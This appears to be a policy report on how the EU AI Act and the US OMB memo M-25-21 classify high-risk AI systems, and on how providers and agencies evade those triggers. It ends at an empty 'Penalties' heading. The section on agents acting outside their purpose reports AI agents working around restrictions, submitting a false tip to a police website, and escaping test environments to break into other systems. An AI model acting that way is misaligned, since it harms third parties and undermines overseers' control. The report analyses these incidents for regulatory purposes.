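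Training the bed forecaster takes far less computing power than the EU's upper line. Suppose its analysts train a model with 1,000 parameters by going through ten years of daily totals 1,000 times. The formula gives 6 × 1,000 × 3,650 × 1,000, or about 2 × 10^10 operations. The EU's upper line is more than 400 trillion times higher. A wrong forecast would still leave patients waiting on trolleys.

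The benefits chatbot and the office that drafts party invitations get the same result because they use the same product. The coding agent's result would not change if the software company revoked its permission to delete databases, or if the company kept the permission but switched to a small distilled model.

### What a model threshold can do for deployments

A model-level trigger can still save deployment assessors a lot of work. If experts spend 200 working days on a model that supports 10,000 deployments, that comes to about ten minutes per deployment. They can look for faults that every deployment inherits, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. That fault matters to the benefits office, which feeds claimants' letters to the chatbot, and to the software company, whose agent reads files from outside. Neither could test for it as well as the provider can. Whatever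 the law requires of them, companies that build products on such models can use the provider's results.

Capability is also useful as a second condition. A more capable agent can do more with the same permissions, so an organisation short of assessors could sensibly start with the most capable of its agents that can change live systems. It would need a list of what each agent is allowed to do, which developers' computation estimates don't include.

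## Classifying general-purpose systems and agents

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses suits a product that does one job, because its provider knows the job before the sale. A general-purpose AI system has no single job. A vendor can sell the same assistant to a bank, a school and a bakery, whose staff decide what to ask of it as they go. The vendor must still classify the assistant's risk before the first sale, based on its own description of what the product is for. Agents make this harder, since they choose their own steps and often work through other companies' software.

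### Products sold for any purpose

Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's May 2026 draft concerns products that their providers present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" in materials including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertising and technical documents. If these materials do not consistently limit the product or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the product's intended purpose and so classify it as high-risk. This applies in particular to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the product can do.

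A ban in the terms of service does not outweigh advertisements that promote the banned use, so a vendor that wants to stay out of the category would have to change its advertisements too.

DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) describes paragraph 12 as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed products. It gives Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal assistant Harvey as examples of multi-purpose tools. The many vendors that promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions would have to change their marketing or accept the high-risk duties.

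The rule is easy to enforce because an inspector can compare an advertisement with the terms of service without seeing any customer's conversations. But it covers only how vendors describe their systems, so a vendor whose assistant ranks job applicants on request could comply with the same wording as one whose assistant refuses.

Small developers worry about the reverse case, a narrow product that runs on a general model. ACT, a trade association for small technology developers, asks the Commission in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) to confirm that such a product is classified by its own stated purpose, not the model's wider abilities. A recipe app would stay out of the category even if its underlying model could also score loan applications. The draft already points this way, since the app has its own provider and documents.

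### When the user becomes the provider

Article 25 of the Act allows responsibility to move after the sale. A deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
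- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. An organisation that puts a general assistant to a listed use must therefore manage its risks, keep technical documentation and check it against the Act's requirements, as if it had built the assistant itself. Article 25 also requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the original provider has forbidden this, the organisation can have a provider's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

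The Commission has not yet explained how much a user must do to change a product's purpose. The threshold could be a single request, a saved prompt that staff reuse for every vacancy, or a custom version loaded with the company's job descriptions. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation.

Two industry groups take nearly opposite positions. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, argues in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer changes the system's purpose and makes the customer responsible. ACT wants assurance that ordinary configuration, fine-tuning or deployment in a particular context will not unexpectedly transfer the duties. Both positions fit the groups' interests, since BSA's members sell general products and ACT's members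 often build on them.

### Tools that work together

An agent that fills a vacancy may use one tool to organise CVs, another to send emails and another to book interviews. Some of these tools would be exempt on their own under the Act's filter. The Commission's examples of exempt software include a tool that puts CVs into a searchable database and one that schedules interviews. Without a further rule, a company could build a complete hiring system out of exempt parts.

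Splitting a system into exempt parts would not avoid classification under paragraph 75 of the draft, because the European Commission would classify parts that jointly influence a decision about an individual as one system. The rule also covers agents whose linked actions together serve a listed purpose.

Paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for procedural or preparatory parts that are "genuinely separable" and do not contribute to the decision. A tool that books interviews with people the recruiter has already chosen would stay exempt, but one that extracts each applicant's skills so that an agent can rank them probably would not.

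The draft is less clear about who is responsible for the combination. A later paper, BSA's *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026), objects that a company with a low-risk product could acquire high-risk duties because a customer attached it to something else. Paragraph 90 supports BSA's reading because it classifies the part itself as high-risk once it belongs to such a combination, although paragraph 75 alone could mean only that whoever joins the parts is responsible for the whole. A company that sells CV-reading software to 500 employers cannot know which of them have connected an agent to it. The Commission could name the company that joins the parts as the provider of the combined system, which would meet the objection without reopening the loophole.

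The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry raises the same problem in its July 2026 statement on the draft, noting that businesses now combine agents from different vendors with open-source components and rule-based tools. It finds "material influence" too vague to show where one system ends and the next begins. It also fears that if the combination profiles people, every AI system in it could become high-risk.

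### A manager ranks job applicants

A hypothetical warehouse company licenses a general assistant for its 200 staff. A manager uploads 60 CVs, asks for the ten best candidates for a supervisor's job, and interviews those ten. Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the filter cannot exempt it because it evaluates individuals from their personal data. Who carries the provider's duties depends on the vendor's materials.

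| The vendor's materials | Provider of the high-risk system | Position of the warehouse company |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude hiring everywhere | The warehouse company, if the request changes the product's purpose | Provider's duties, perhaps without the vendor's documents |
| Exclude hiring in the terms, but show recruiters in the advertisements | The vendor | Deployer's duties |
| Advertise the assistant for hiring | The vendor | Deployer's duties |
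| Offer it for any task and exclude nothing | The vendor, under paragraph 12 | Deployer's duties |

If the vendor consistently prohibited use in hiring, the company becomes responsible for a system whose training data and test results it has never seen. It could not realistically meet the requirements, so its only sensible course is to stop using the system for hiring. The law would effectively ban this use of the product, which is reasonable if the company knows about it.

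If the vendor advertised the assistant for hiring, it should have treated the product as high-risk before selling it. The company then has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions, having a trained person oversee the system and telling applicants about it. The company can also check the EU database of high-risk systems. If an assistant advertised for hiring isn't listed there, somebody has probably misclassified it.

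If the manager left no record, the legal answers in the table stay the same, but nobody can apply them. The company does not know that it has become a provider or deployer of a high-risk system. The vendor may have the conversation on its servers but has no reason to search it. The 50 applicants who were not invited receive an ordinary rejection. National authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules, but they do this by checking the vendor's paperwork, which may be in order.

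Classification can also depend on how the request is worded. BSA wants the filter to cover tools that check whether applicants have the experience a recruiter has specified, provided a recruiter reviews the result. Asking which of the 60 applicants have run a warehouse shift would then be exempt, but asking for the best ten would not. The Commission's draft treats both requests as high-risk if the answer affects who gets onto the shortlist. The Commission's position is easier to defend, because an applicant whom the assistant wrongly marks as inexperienced loses the job whichever question the recruiter asked.

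The benefits chatbot from the earlier sections belongs in the last row of the table if its vendor sells it for any task. The vendor would be the provider and the benefits office would be a deployer, unless the vendor had excluded such uses throughout its materials.

### Too many systems or too few

A rule that classifies a general-purpose product as a whole can cover too many deployments or too few. Suppose 10,000 organisations use the same assistant, and 200 of them use it for something on the high-risk list. Classifying the assistant as high-risk would also bring the other 9,800 under scrutiny, while leaving it off the list would miss the 200.

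| Rule | Listed uses covered (of 200) | Other uses covered (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Every assistant sold for general use is high-risk | 200 | 9,800 |
| Any disclaimer removes the assistant, and nobody takes over the duties | 0 | 0 |
| A consistent exclusion moves the duties to deployers, a quarter of whom notice | 50 | 0 |

The first rule misses no dangerous deployments, but it also labels harmless ones high-risk. An office drafting party invitations would be using a high-risk system, so the label would not help an authority find the dangerous deployments. The vendor would also have to prepare for every listed use at once, from marking exams to examining asylum claims, and a single risk file covering all of them would probably be thin on each.

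The second rule is worse, because a provider can avoid the duties by adding one sentence to its terms of service. The Commission wrote paragraph 12 largely to prevent this.

The third row is a likely outcome of the draft, though the figure of a quarter is a guess. A strict rule gives vendors a strong reason to exclude the listed uses everywhere, since writing exclusions is much cheaper than complying in eight areas. The duty then passes to customers under Article 25, and many of them will never have heard of it. It is also possible that a vendor that earns money from recruiters could sell a separate, properly documented hiring edition and exclude hiring only from its general product, which would be a better outcome. How many listed uses the rule covers therefore depends on whether the hiring market is worth the cost to vendors, and on how many deployers recognise when their own staff change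 a system's purpose.

### What the consultation responses object to

When the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that business groups had told the Commission the draft would sweep general-purpose AI (GPAI) into the high-risk category. BSA wrote that several paragraphs together "effectively eliminate the GPAI system category". It argues that a general system can by nature do many things, so a rule that counts every feasible and foreseeable use would judge systems by their capability instead of their purpose.

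BSA partly overstates what the draft requires. It describes the draft as requiring providers to prevent every high-risk use, but paragraph 12 asks them only to limit or exclude such uses consistently in their materials. A product's capability matters only if its provider has presented it broadly and without consistent limits. BSA's request for examples of adequate wording is better justified, because the draft has none.

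The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry raises a better legal point. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as something outside a system's intended purpose, yet paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to decide what falls inside it. If a vendor sells an assistant for general office work and a manager uses it to rank applicants, that could count as either misuse or intended use. BSA would solve this by deleting the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses. Vendors that advertise their products for hiring would still be covered, but a vendor that didn't mention hiring would have a much better argument for leaving the duties to its customers. The vendor knows more than its customers about how the product was built and tested, so the sentence seems worth keeping in a clearer form.

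The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, accepts that a general-purpose model can become high-risk in deployment even if its original provider never intended that, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. It wants the Commission to specify when a deployer that changes a system's purpose becomes its provider. It also criticises examples in the draft that seem to treat a system as not high-risk if humans oversee it, because reviewers may defer to the software.

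The German Chamber wants nearly the opposite on that last point. It asks the Commission to consider a system's autonomy, and not to presume that agents which automate routine tasks under human review are high-risk merely because several AI components interact. The evidence on automation bias supports CDT Europe's position for agents that evaluate people. The Chamber's request is sensible for agents that only move files between systems, and paragraph 76 partly meets it.

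Both business groups also want leniency for honest mistakes. The Chamber would reserve sanctions for deliberate misrepresentation, and BSA proposes a transition period in which good-faith misuse of the filter does not count as evasion. Some leniency may make paperwork franker, because companies would have less reason to have a lawyer polish every description. It would also give a defence to a vendor that never meant its exclusions seriously.

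### When to classify again

A provider classifies its system before selling it, so the classification is based on the system as it was at that time. General assistants and agents change more often than most products, and the Act treats three kinds of change differently.

When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the system's intended purpose stays the same, so its class normally does too. If the system is high-risk, the provider needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. A hiring tool with a new model might start ranking women lower while its purpose stays the same, and whether anyone must reassess it could depend on how the provider described future updates. If the system is not high-risk, replacing the model usually triggers nothing.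 Paragraph 12 allows one exception, since a more capable model can make new high-risk uses feasible. For example, an assistant that gains the ability to analyse video could assess job interviews.

A deployer can change an agent's classification by connecting new tools. An agent that only books interviews is exempt until someone gives it access to the CVs and tells it to offer the first slots to the strongest applicants. Under paragraph 75, the combination then influences who gets the job and must be classified as a whole. An administrator can make that change in a minute, without buying anything or consulting the vendor.

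Staff may also start using the same product for a new purpose, the case Article 25 addresses. For general assistants, this is the change that matters most, and it leaves the fewest traces because the software stays the same.

The German Chamber notes that uncertainty about the original purpose makes all of this harder, including the Act's exemption for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start. If a product's purpose always included everything, using it for hiring arguably doesn't change that purpose. An assistant first sold in 2027 might then keep its exemption until its design changed significantly, even if thousands of employers began to rank applicants with it.

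Organisations that want to avoid these arguments can decide in advance which events reopen a classification. A new model version, a new tool or permission, and a new group of people affected would cover most cases. Deployers control the last two, so a vendor's update notices are not enough.

### Agents that act outside their purpose

All the rules so far assume that a system does what someone intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

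In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026).

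A purpose-based trigger would not have flagged that agent. The list's law enforcement entries cover systems for use by the police or on their behalf, and nobody had intended this one for police work. An overseer who classified the agent beforehand would have correctly put it outside the category. The Act does require providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when they manage risks, but only for systems that are already high-risk, so unplanned behaviour has almost no influence on classification.

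The agent could do this because it had access to a live website that accepted submissions from anyone. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits what an agent can reach, whatever its purpose. A trigger based on access would flag any agent that can send messages, submit forms, spend money or change live systems. This would include the coding agent, which the high-risk list usually leaves out, but also many harmless agents, since most useful ones can change something.

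### Whether the Act covers testing

Some of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so the Act may not have applied to them. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in the Act covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as soon as that month.

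Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which seems to include an agent acting on a real website. But Article 3 defines such testing as temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies. A company could reply that an agent which reached the internet through a configuration error was not undergoing that kind of test. On this reading, the Act would cover a planned test on real websites but not an accidental one, a result legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

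The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, and customers could already buy Claude Haiku 4.5 when it sent the false tip. A company might still argue that it was testing a new system built around a released model. Anthropic's report also covers internal use, which is hard to describe as testing. However, the Act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, and Anthropic is an American company.

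Even if the exclusion does not apply, the high-risk rules would add little, because the agents' intended purposes were probably not on the high-risk list and those rules do not take effect until December 2027. The Act's rules for general-purpose models are a more likely basis for any case. They already apply, and the provider of a model that meets the systemic-risk test has the same duties whether or not an agent built on it stays within its purpose.

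## Stopping deployments from slipping past the trigger

Nearly all of these rules rely on organisations to classify their own systems, so an organisation can escape a duty without making its system any safer. It may also classify its system honestly but wrongly, because the tests are vague. Each way of evading a duty looks the same on paper as an innocent choice.

| Way out | Evasive version | Innocent version |
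|---|---|---|
| Redescribing the purpose | A vendor renames its candidate ranking "CV organisation" | The vendor has removed the ranking feature |
| Splitting the system | An employer buys one tool to score skills, one to score experience and one to add up the scores | Three teams bought three products years apart |
| Staying just under a number | A developer leaves part of a model's training out of its count | The developer stopped because the model was no longer improving |
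| Adding a nominal human | An official signs 200 refusals an hour | The official reads each file and often disagrees with the software |
| Claiming an exemption | An office calls a system in daily use a pilot | The office is testing the system on a few volunteers |

An overseer who sees only the final classification cannot tell the two versions apart. US federal agencies are a useful place to look for more evidence because they publish their classifications and, for some systems, their reasons.

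### The "principal basis" test

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called memorandum M-25-21, sets the federal rules for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit or government services. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. An employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the system.

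OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding benefits claims. An agency can release a use from this presumption if an official explains in writing why it does not meet the definition of high-impact and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can reverse the decision at any time and must give OMB the written explanation on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

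An agency can still argue that a deployment falls outside OMB's test because its staff rely mainly on their own reading of the file. OMB did write "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one, and it added that human oversight does not rule out the high-impact label. The Biden administration's test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is easier to meet. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the new definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, thinks the wording may confuse some officials and give others a loophole, and finds it much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all. A test based on that would be harder to evade, but without exceptions it would also cover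 a grammar checker that an official uses on refusal letters.

A second problem is in the list itself. OMB presumes a use in the 15 categories to be high-impact only if the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. This wording can be read to require an official to apply that test before the presumption arises. An official who decides that the output is not a principal basis could then conclude that there is no presumption to release the use from, and so no justification to record. Many agencies evidently read the list more broadly, since they recorded releases.

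For the four test deployments, assuming that a federal agency runs each one, the memorandum works out as follows.

| Deployment | Presumed high-impact? | The agency's likely argument for release |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | Yes, as pre-employment screening | A recruiter interviews candidates and makes the choice |
| Bed forecaster | Probably not, but it may meet the general definition because it affects health | Managers also ask the wards what they expect |
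| Benefits chatbot | Yes, as adjudication of benefits | A caseworker signs each decision |
| Coding agent | Only if the live systems are critical, such as traffic control | It is a pilot |

The general definition could cover the bed forecaster, which is not on the European list. The argument about human judgement does not apply to the coding agent, because the agent acts without human approval.

### 445 designated, 110 released

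AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilt the 2025 figures from OMB's machine-readable file. Agencies designated 445 uses as high-impact. They presumed another 110 to be high-impact but then released them. Anyone who searches the file for "high-impact" will count 555, because the label for released uses also contains that term.

| Agency | High-impact | All uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
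| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

The HHS figure stands out because the department's work affects so many people's health. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Wirtschafter said the memorandum practically has a category built for the department. Both of HHS's high-impact uses were still in development, although a contractor had been using one of the tools since 2024. By HHS's own labels, then, none of its fully deployed systems needed the safeguards.

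A low share of high-impact uses does not prove that an agency has misclassified anything. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI is still in research because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The mix of uses at HHS partly explains its low share. Brookings counted 20% of them as health and medical, compared with 45% at Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. A high share can also reflect caution. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the high-impact uses at Veterans Affairs include a voice bot for its call centres, which another agency might not have classified as high-impact.

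The release rate gives an overseer a better reason to question HHS than the 0.4% does, because it covers only uses that the agency itself thought might be high-impact. HHS released 13 uses it had presumed to be high-impact and designated two, a release rate of 87%. The other agencies released 97 and designated 443, a rate of 18%. The comparison is rough, since some of the 443 may fall outside OMB's 15 categories and HHS's rate is based on only 15 uses.

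### The refugee office's two tools

The Office of Refugee Resettlement, part of HHS, cares for children who are in the United States without a parent, including some whom border officers separated from their parents. Under a court settlement in *Ms. L. v. ICE*, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) must send the office certain details about the parent. These details arrive as free text that sometimes leaves out required items, and the office used to track them by hand and inconsistently.

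The office now uses a tool from the data company Palantir to pull the details out of the text, check whether any are missing and put them into a searchable form. In 2024 HHS labelled the tool safety-impacting, a predecessor of the high-impact label. The department explained in its inventory entry for that year, *Structuring and Validating Completeness of Case Data Information*, that staff do the final review.

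In 2025 HHS presumed the tool to be high-impact but then decided it was not, saying that it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and that its output is not a principal basis for any significant decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, replied in FedScoop that there is very little room for error with separated children. Anex-Ries also questioned whether HHS had read the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and noted that the justification is only two sentences long. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that outsiders cannot check agencies' exceptions without fuller explanations.

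HHS's reason is plausible. Copying a parent's name from a notice into a database is not a decision about the child, and the test had become narrower since 2024, so the label could change even if nobody was trying to avoid scrutiny. The tool could still lead to harm if it wrongly marks a notice as complete, because staff might then never ask CBP for the missing details. OMB anticipated this kind of case, warning of risks that arise when AI works in the background or "silently declines to take an action". Whether the output is a principal basis for not following up depends on how often staff reread the original notice after the tool marks it complete. The office could measure this in a week, but the published reason doesn't include that figure.

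The office's second tool reads "notices of concern", reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. The office receives hundreds a day and has too few staff to keep up. In its 2024 entry, *Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions*, HHS explained that AI would recommend which notices staff should read first, "but not make decisions". The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a different title, with no mention of priorities. HHS released that use too, for nearly the same reason.

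If HHS removed the ranking feature, the tool became less risky and deserved a lighter classification. If it removed only the sentence, the risk is unchanged, because a notice the software ranks last in a long backlog may still wait for weeks. Anyone could tell which happened by watching a staff member use the tool for ten minutes.

HHS also plans to use AI to read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". It neither designated this use high-impact nor presumed it to be, so it did not have to publish a reason for its decision. OMB's definition of high-impact AI covers access to education, and a first round of scoring can end an application. If the system is used as described, it looks like a stronger candidate for the label than either of the refugee office's tools, but it gets less attention because HHS never presumed it to be high-impact.

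### Changes around the deadline

The April 2026 deadline, backed by a duty to stop non-compliant uses, changed some agencies' behaviour. Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and the Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

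Other agencies changed the labels instead. The Department of Energy had two deployed high-impact uses at one of its laboratories, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and reclassified them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to the development stage, which also exempted them. Some of these changes may have been overdue corrections. A general office assistant doesn't look like the principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and Energy may have been too cautious at first. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that the department had set up a working group with a checklist for such decisions. The timing is still questionable, because an agency that corrects its labels only when they begin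 to impose requirements will probably correct only the ones that are too strict.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the new version with the one from January:

- CBP released a mobile identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had already published.
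- The department released a database that uses facial recognition to detect visa fraud, with the reason that it works as an advanced search function.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact.

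A pilot is exempt from the safeguards only if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. To check whether the plate reader qualifies, an overseer would need the certificate, the planned end date and the number of plates read per day. The upgrade of the screening tool shows that a second review can also make a classification stricter.

Agencies have hardly used waivers, the official way to skip a safeguard. In 2025 FedScoop found no agency that confirmed granting one, and in April 2026 the Energy Department was one of the few with a waiver in use. A waiver takes more effort than a release. The chief AI officer must approve it personally, base it on a risk assessment of the specific system, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify it again every year. A release needs a written explanation from any appropriate official. The 110 releases may all be correct,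 but when one way to avoid the safeguards is much easier than the others, rule-makers should expect agencies to use it most of the time.

### Telling an honest error from evasion

Honest errors should add flags as well as remove them, while evasion only removes them. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the flag and 32 (15%) lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Of the roughly 800 that had not been flagged, only eight (about 1%) gained one.

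This pattern fits evasion, but it also fits agencies applying a narrower definition in good faith, and they cited the "principal basis" test for more than half of the downgrades. The April and July revisions, made just before a deadline, are stronger evidence of evasion because the definition stayed the same, whereas it changed between 2024 and 2025.

A better test would compare the agency's classifications with those of outside reviewers who have nothing to gain. Suppose two such reviewers each classify 100 released uses from full descriptions, without seeing the agency's answers. If they disagree with each other about 25 uses, the definition is vague, and an agency that disagrees with each of them about 25 is doing no worse than they are. If they agree on 95 and both call 40 of those high-impact, the agency has been careless or biased. Trained practitioners have difficulty with the EU's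 categories, which suggests that a lot of disagreement would be honest.

Records of use also provide evidence. If officials accept 99.5% of a system's recommendations and spend 20 seconds on each, human review is nominal, regardless of what the agency wrote. Logs would also show whether a "pilot" has 12 users or 12,000. To prove intent, an investigator would need emails or minutes in which staff discuss how to avoid the duty, but intent matters only for punishment. A separated child or a rejected applicant needs the safeguards just as much if the agency made an honest mistake.

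### Thresholds in other fields

When a trigger is a number, overseers can look for evasion statistically. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Without such a threshold, the number of firms should fall smoothly as size increases. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer just above. They estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

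A bulge of firms just below a headcount threshold can form because firms stop hiring or because they misreport how many people they employ. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu (2022) compared different official records of French firms and attributed much of the bulge to under-reporting. AI developers could likewise stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in either way. A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations, which would make its model slightly weaker than it could have been, or leave half of its reinforcement learning out of the reported total, which would not change the model. Regulators could check for a bulge only if they also collected figures from developers below the threshold.

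The AI Act exempts systems already on the market, so providers may rush to sell before the 2 December 2027 cutoff. A jump in first sales just before that date would suggest that they did. The "principal basis" criterion can't be checked this way, because nobody records how close a use came to meeting it.

Environmental law has long dealt with projects that stay below size thresholds. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, found signs that American livestock farms kept below the size at which federal water pollution rules applied to them. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the EU Court of Justice reviewed Irish rules requiring an environmental impact assessment for peat extraction only from 50 hectares upward. No peat project had been assessed, although machines had made small-scale cutting far more intensive and bogs were disappearing. The court held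 that Ireland should have considered the combined effect of projects, so that nobody could avoid the law by splitting a project into smaller ones.

Many of the people cutting peat on small plots were probably not trying to evade the rules, but the bogs still disappeared. This is a good argument for basing rules on combined effects, regardless of motive, as the European Commission's draft rule on split AI systems does.

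### Written reasons

The easiest countermeasure is to make the organisation write down why the trigger does not apply. The GDPR, the AI Act and M-25-21 all require this in some form. Somebody then has to commit to a reason, which an inspector can later check against the facts. An honest organisation can also use the record to show that it considered the question.

Federal agencies sometimes give little or no reason. HHS gave almost the same two-sentence reason for both of the refugee office's tools, and CBP gave none for its mobile identity tool. Tom Bowman of CDT told FedScoop that files contain less information once DHS decides a system is less risky than it first thought, although these are the decisions that most need an explanation.

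A better form would ask factual questions whose answers could be proved wrong, such as who reads the output, what else they read, how often staff departed from it last month, and what happens to a person if the output is wrong and nobody notices. For a system not yet in use, the agency could give estimates and replace them after three months. The agency should also have to keep the earlier version whenever it changes a classification, so that nobody can delete safeguard information along with the label.

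### The dispute over public registration

Publishing classifications lets outsiders look for mistakes that the authorities have no time to find. Reporters noticed HHS's downgrades only because both years' inventories were public. OMB lets agencies withhold a use on legal grounds, but not to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or violations of law. By AI Analytics' count, agencies across the government withheld details of only 24 uses.

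The EU nearly gave up public registration for the systems where it is most useful. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus that providers should no longer have to register the systems they exempt under the AI Act's filter. Providers would still have assessed their systems before selling them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains, but outsiders would not have known which ones they had exempted.

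The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected in a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026 (Pingen, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, 2026). In a press release the next day, they warned that the change would give providers "an undesirable incentive" to claim exemptions unduly and avoid public scrutiny (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They supported the general aim of reducing paperwork.

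The European Union's July 2026 amendment keeps the registration duty, which its preamble describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortens the form. Providers of filtered systems no longer have to submit two of the original nine items: a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the member states where it is available. They still have to name the system, describe its intended purpose and state which of the filter's conditions they rely on. National authorities can also ask for the provider's full written assessment.

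The compromise preserves the register's basic function. If a provider describes a tool that scores job applicants and claims it performs a narrow procedural task, a trade union or a journalist can spot the contradiction. But deleting the summary is hard to justify as a saving, since the provider has to write the full assessment anyway and could summarise it in a few minutes. Outsiders will now see a provider's claim without the reasons for it, and will have to persuade an authority to ask for them. Without the list of countries, an authority in Portugal will also find it harder to tell which of the exempted systems are on sale there.

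Registration has a gap that neither side in the dispute discussed much. A provider must register a filtered system only if it accepts that the system is on the high-risk list, so one that wants to avoid attention can argue that its product never belonged there and register nothing. Much the same gap left HHS's scholarship tool without a published reason.

### Outside reclassification

Reasons and registers achieve little unless somebody can overrule a decision that a deployment falls outside the trigger. Under M-25-21, the agency's chief AI officer has that power but must also promote the agency's use of AI, so the incentive problem remains at a higher level. Some agencies add a second opinion. According to FedScoop, the Department of Transportation has a committee that advises on whether a use could affect safety or rights. However, its members still work for the department that wants to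 use the system.

An outside reviewer has less to gain from a lenient answer. The DHS Privacy Office already plays a similar role for PIAs. Under the AI Act, national authorities can go further and order a provider to comply if they disagree with its classification. But an outsider knows less about how staff use a system and may judge it from the same thin description the agency published.

Reviewing exemptions takes far less time than reviewing everything. At half a working day each, reviewing the 110 released federal uses would take 440 hours, or a little over a quarter of one person's working year. OMB can already ask for the documents. Reviewing only releases would miss uses like the scholarship tool, so some of the time should go to uses that agencies never presumed to be high-impact, perhaps picked at random.

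The EU's task is harder because nobody knows how many systems providers will exempt, and because most national authorities are only starting work. These authorities could begin with entries where the system's stated purpose is a poor match for the condition claimed for exemption. A clerk could identify these entries from the register.

### Penalties

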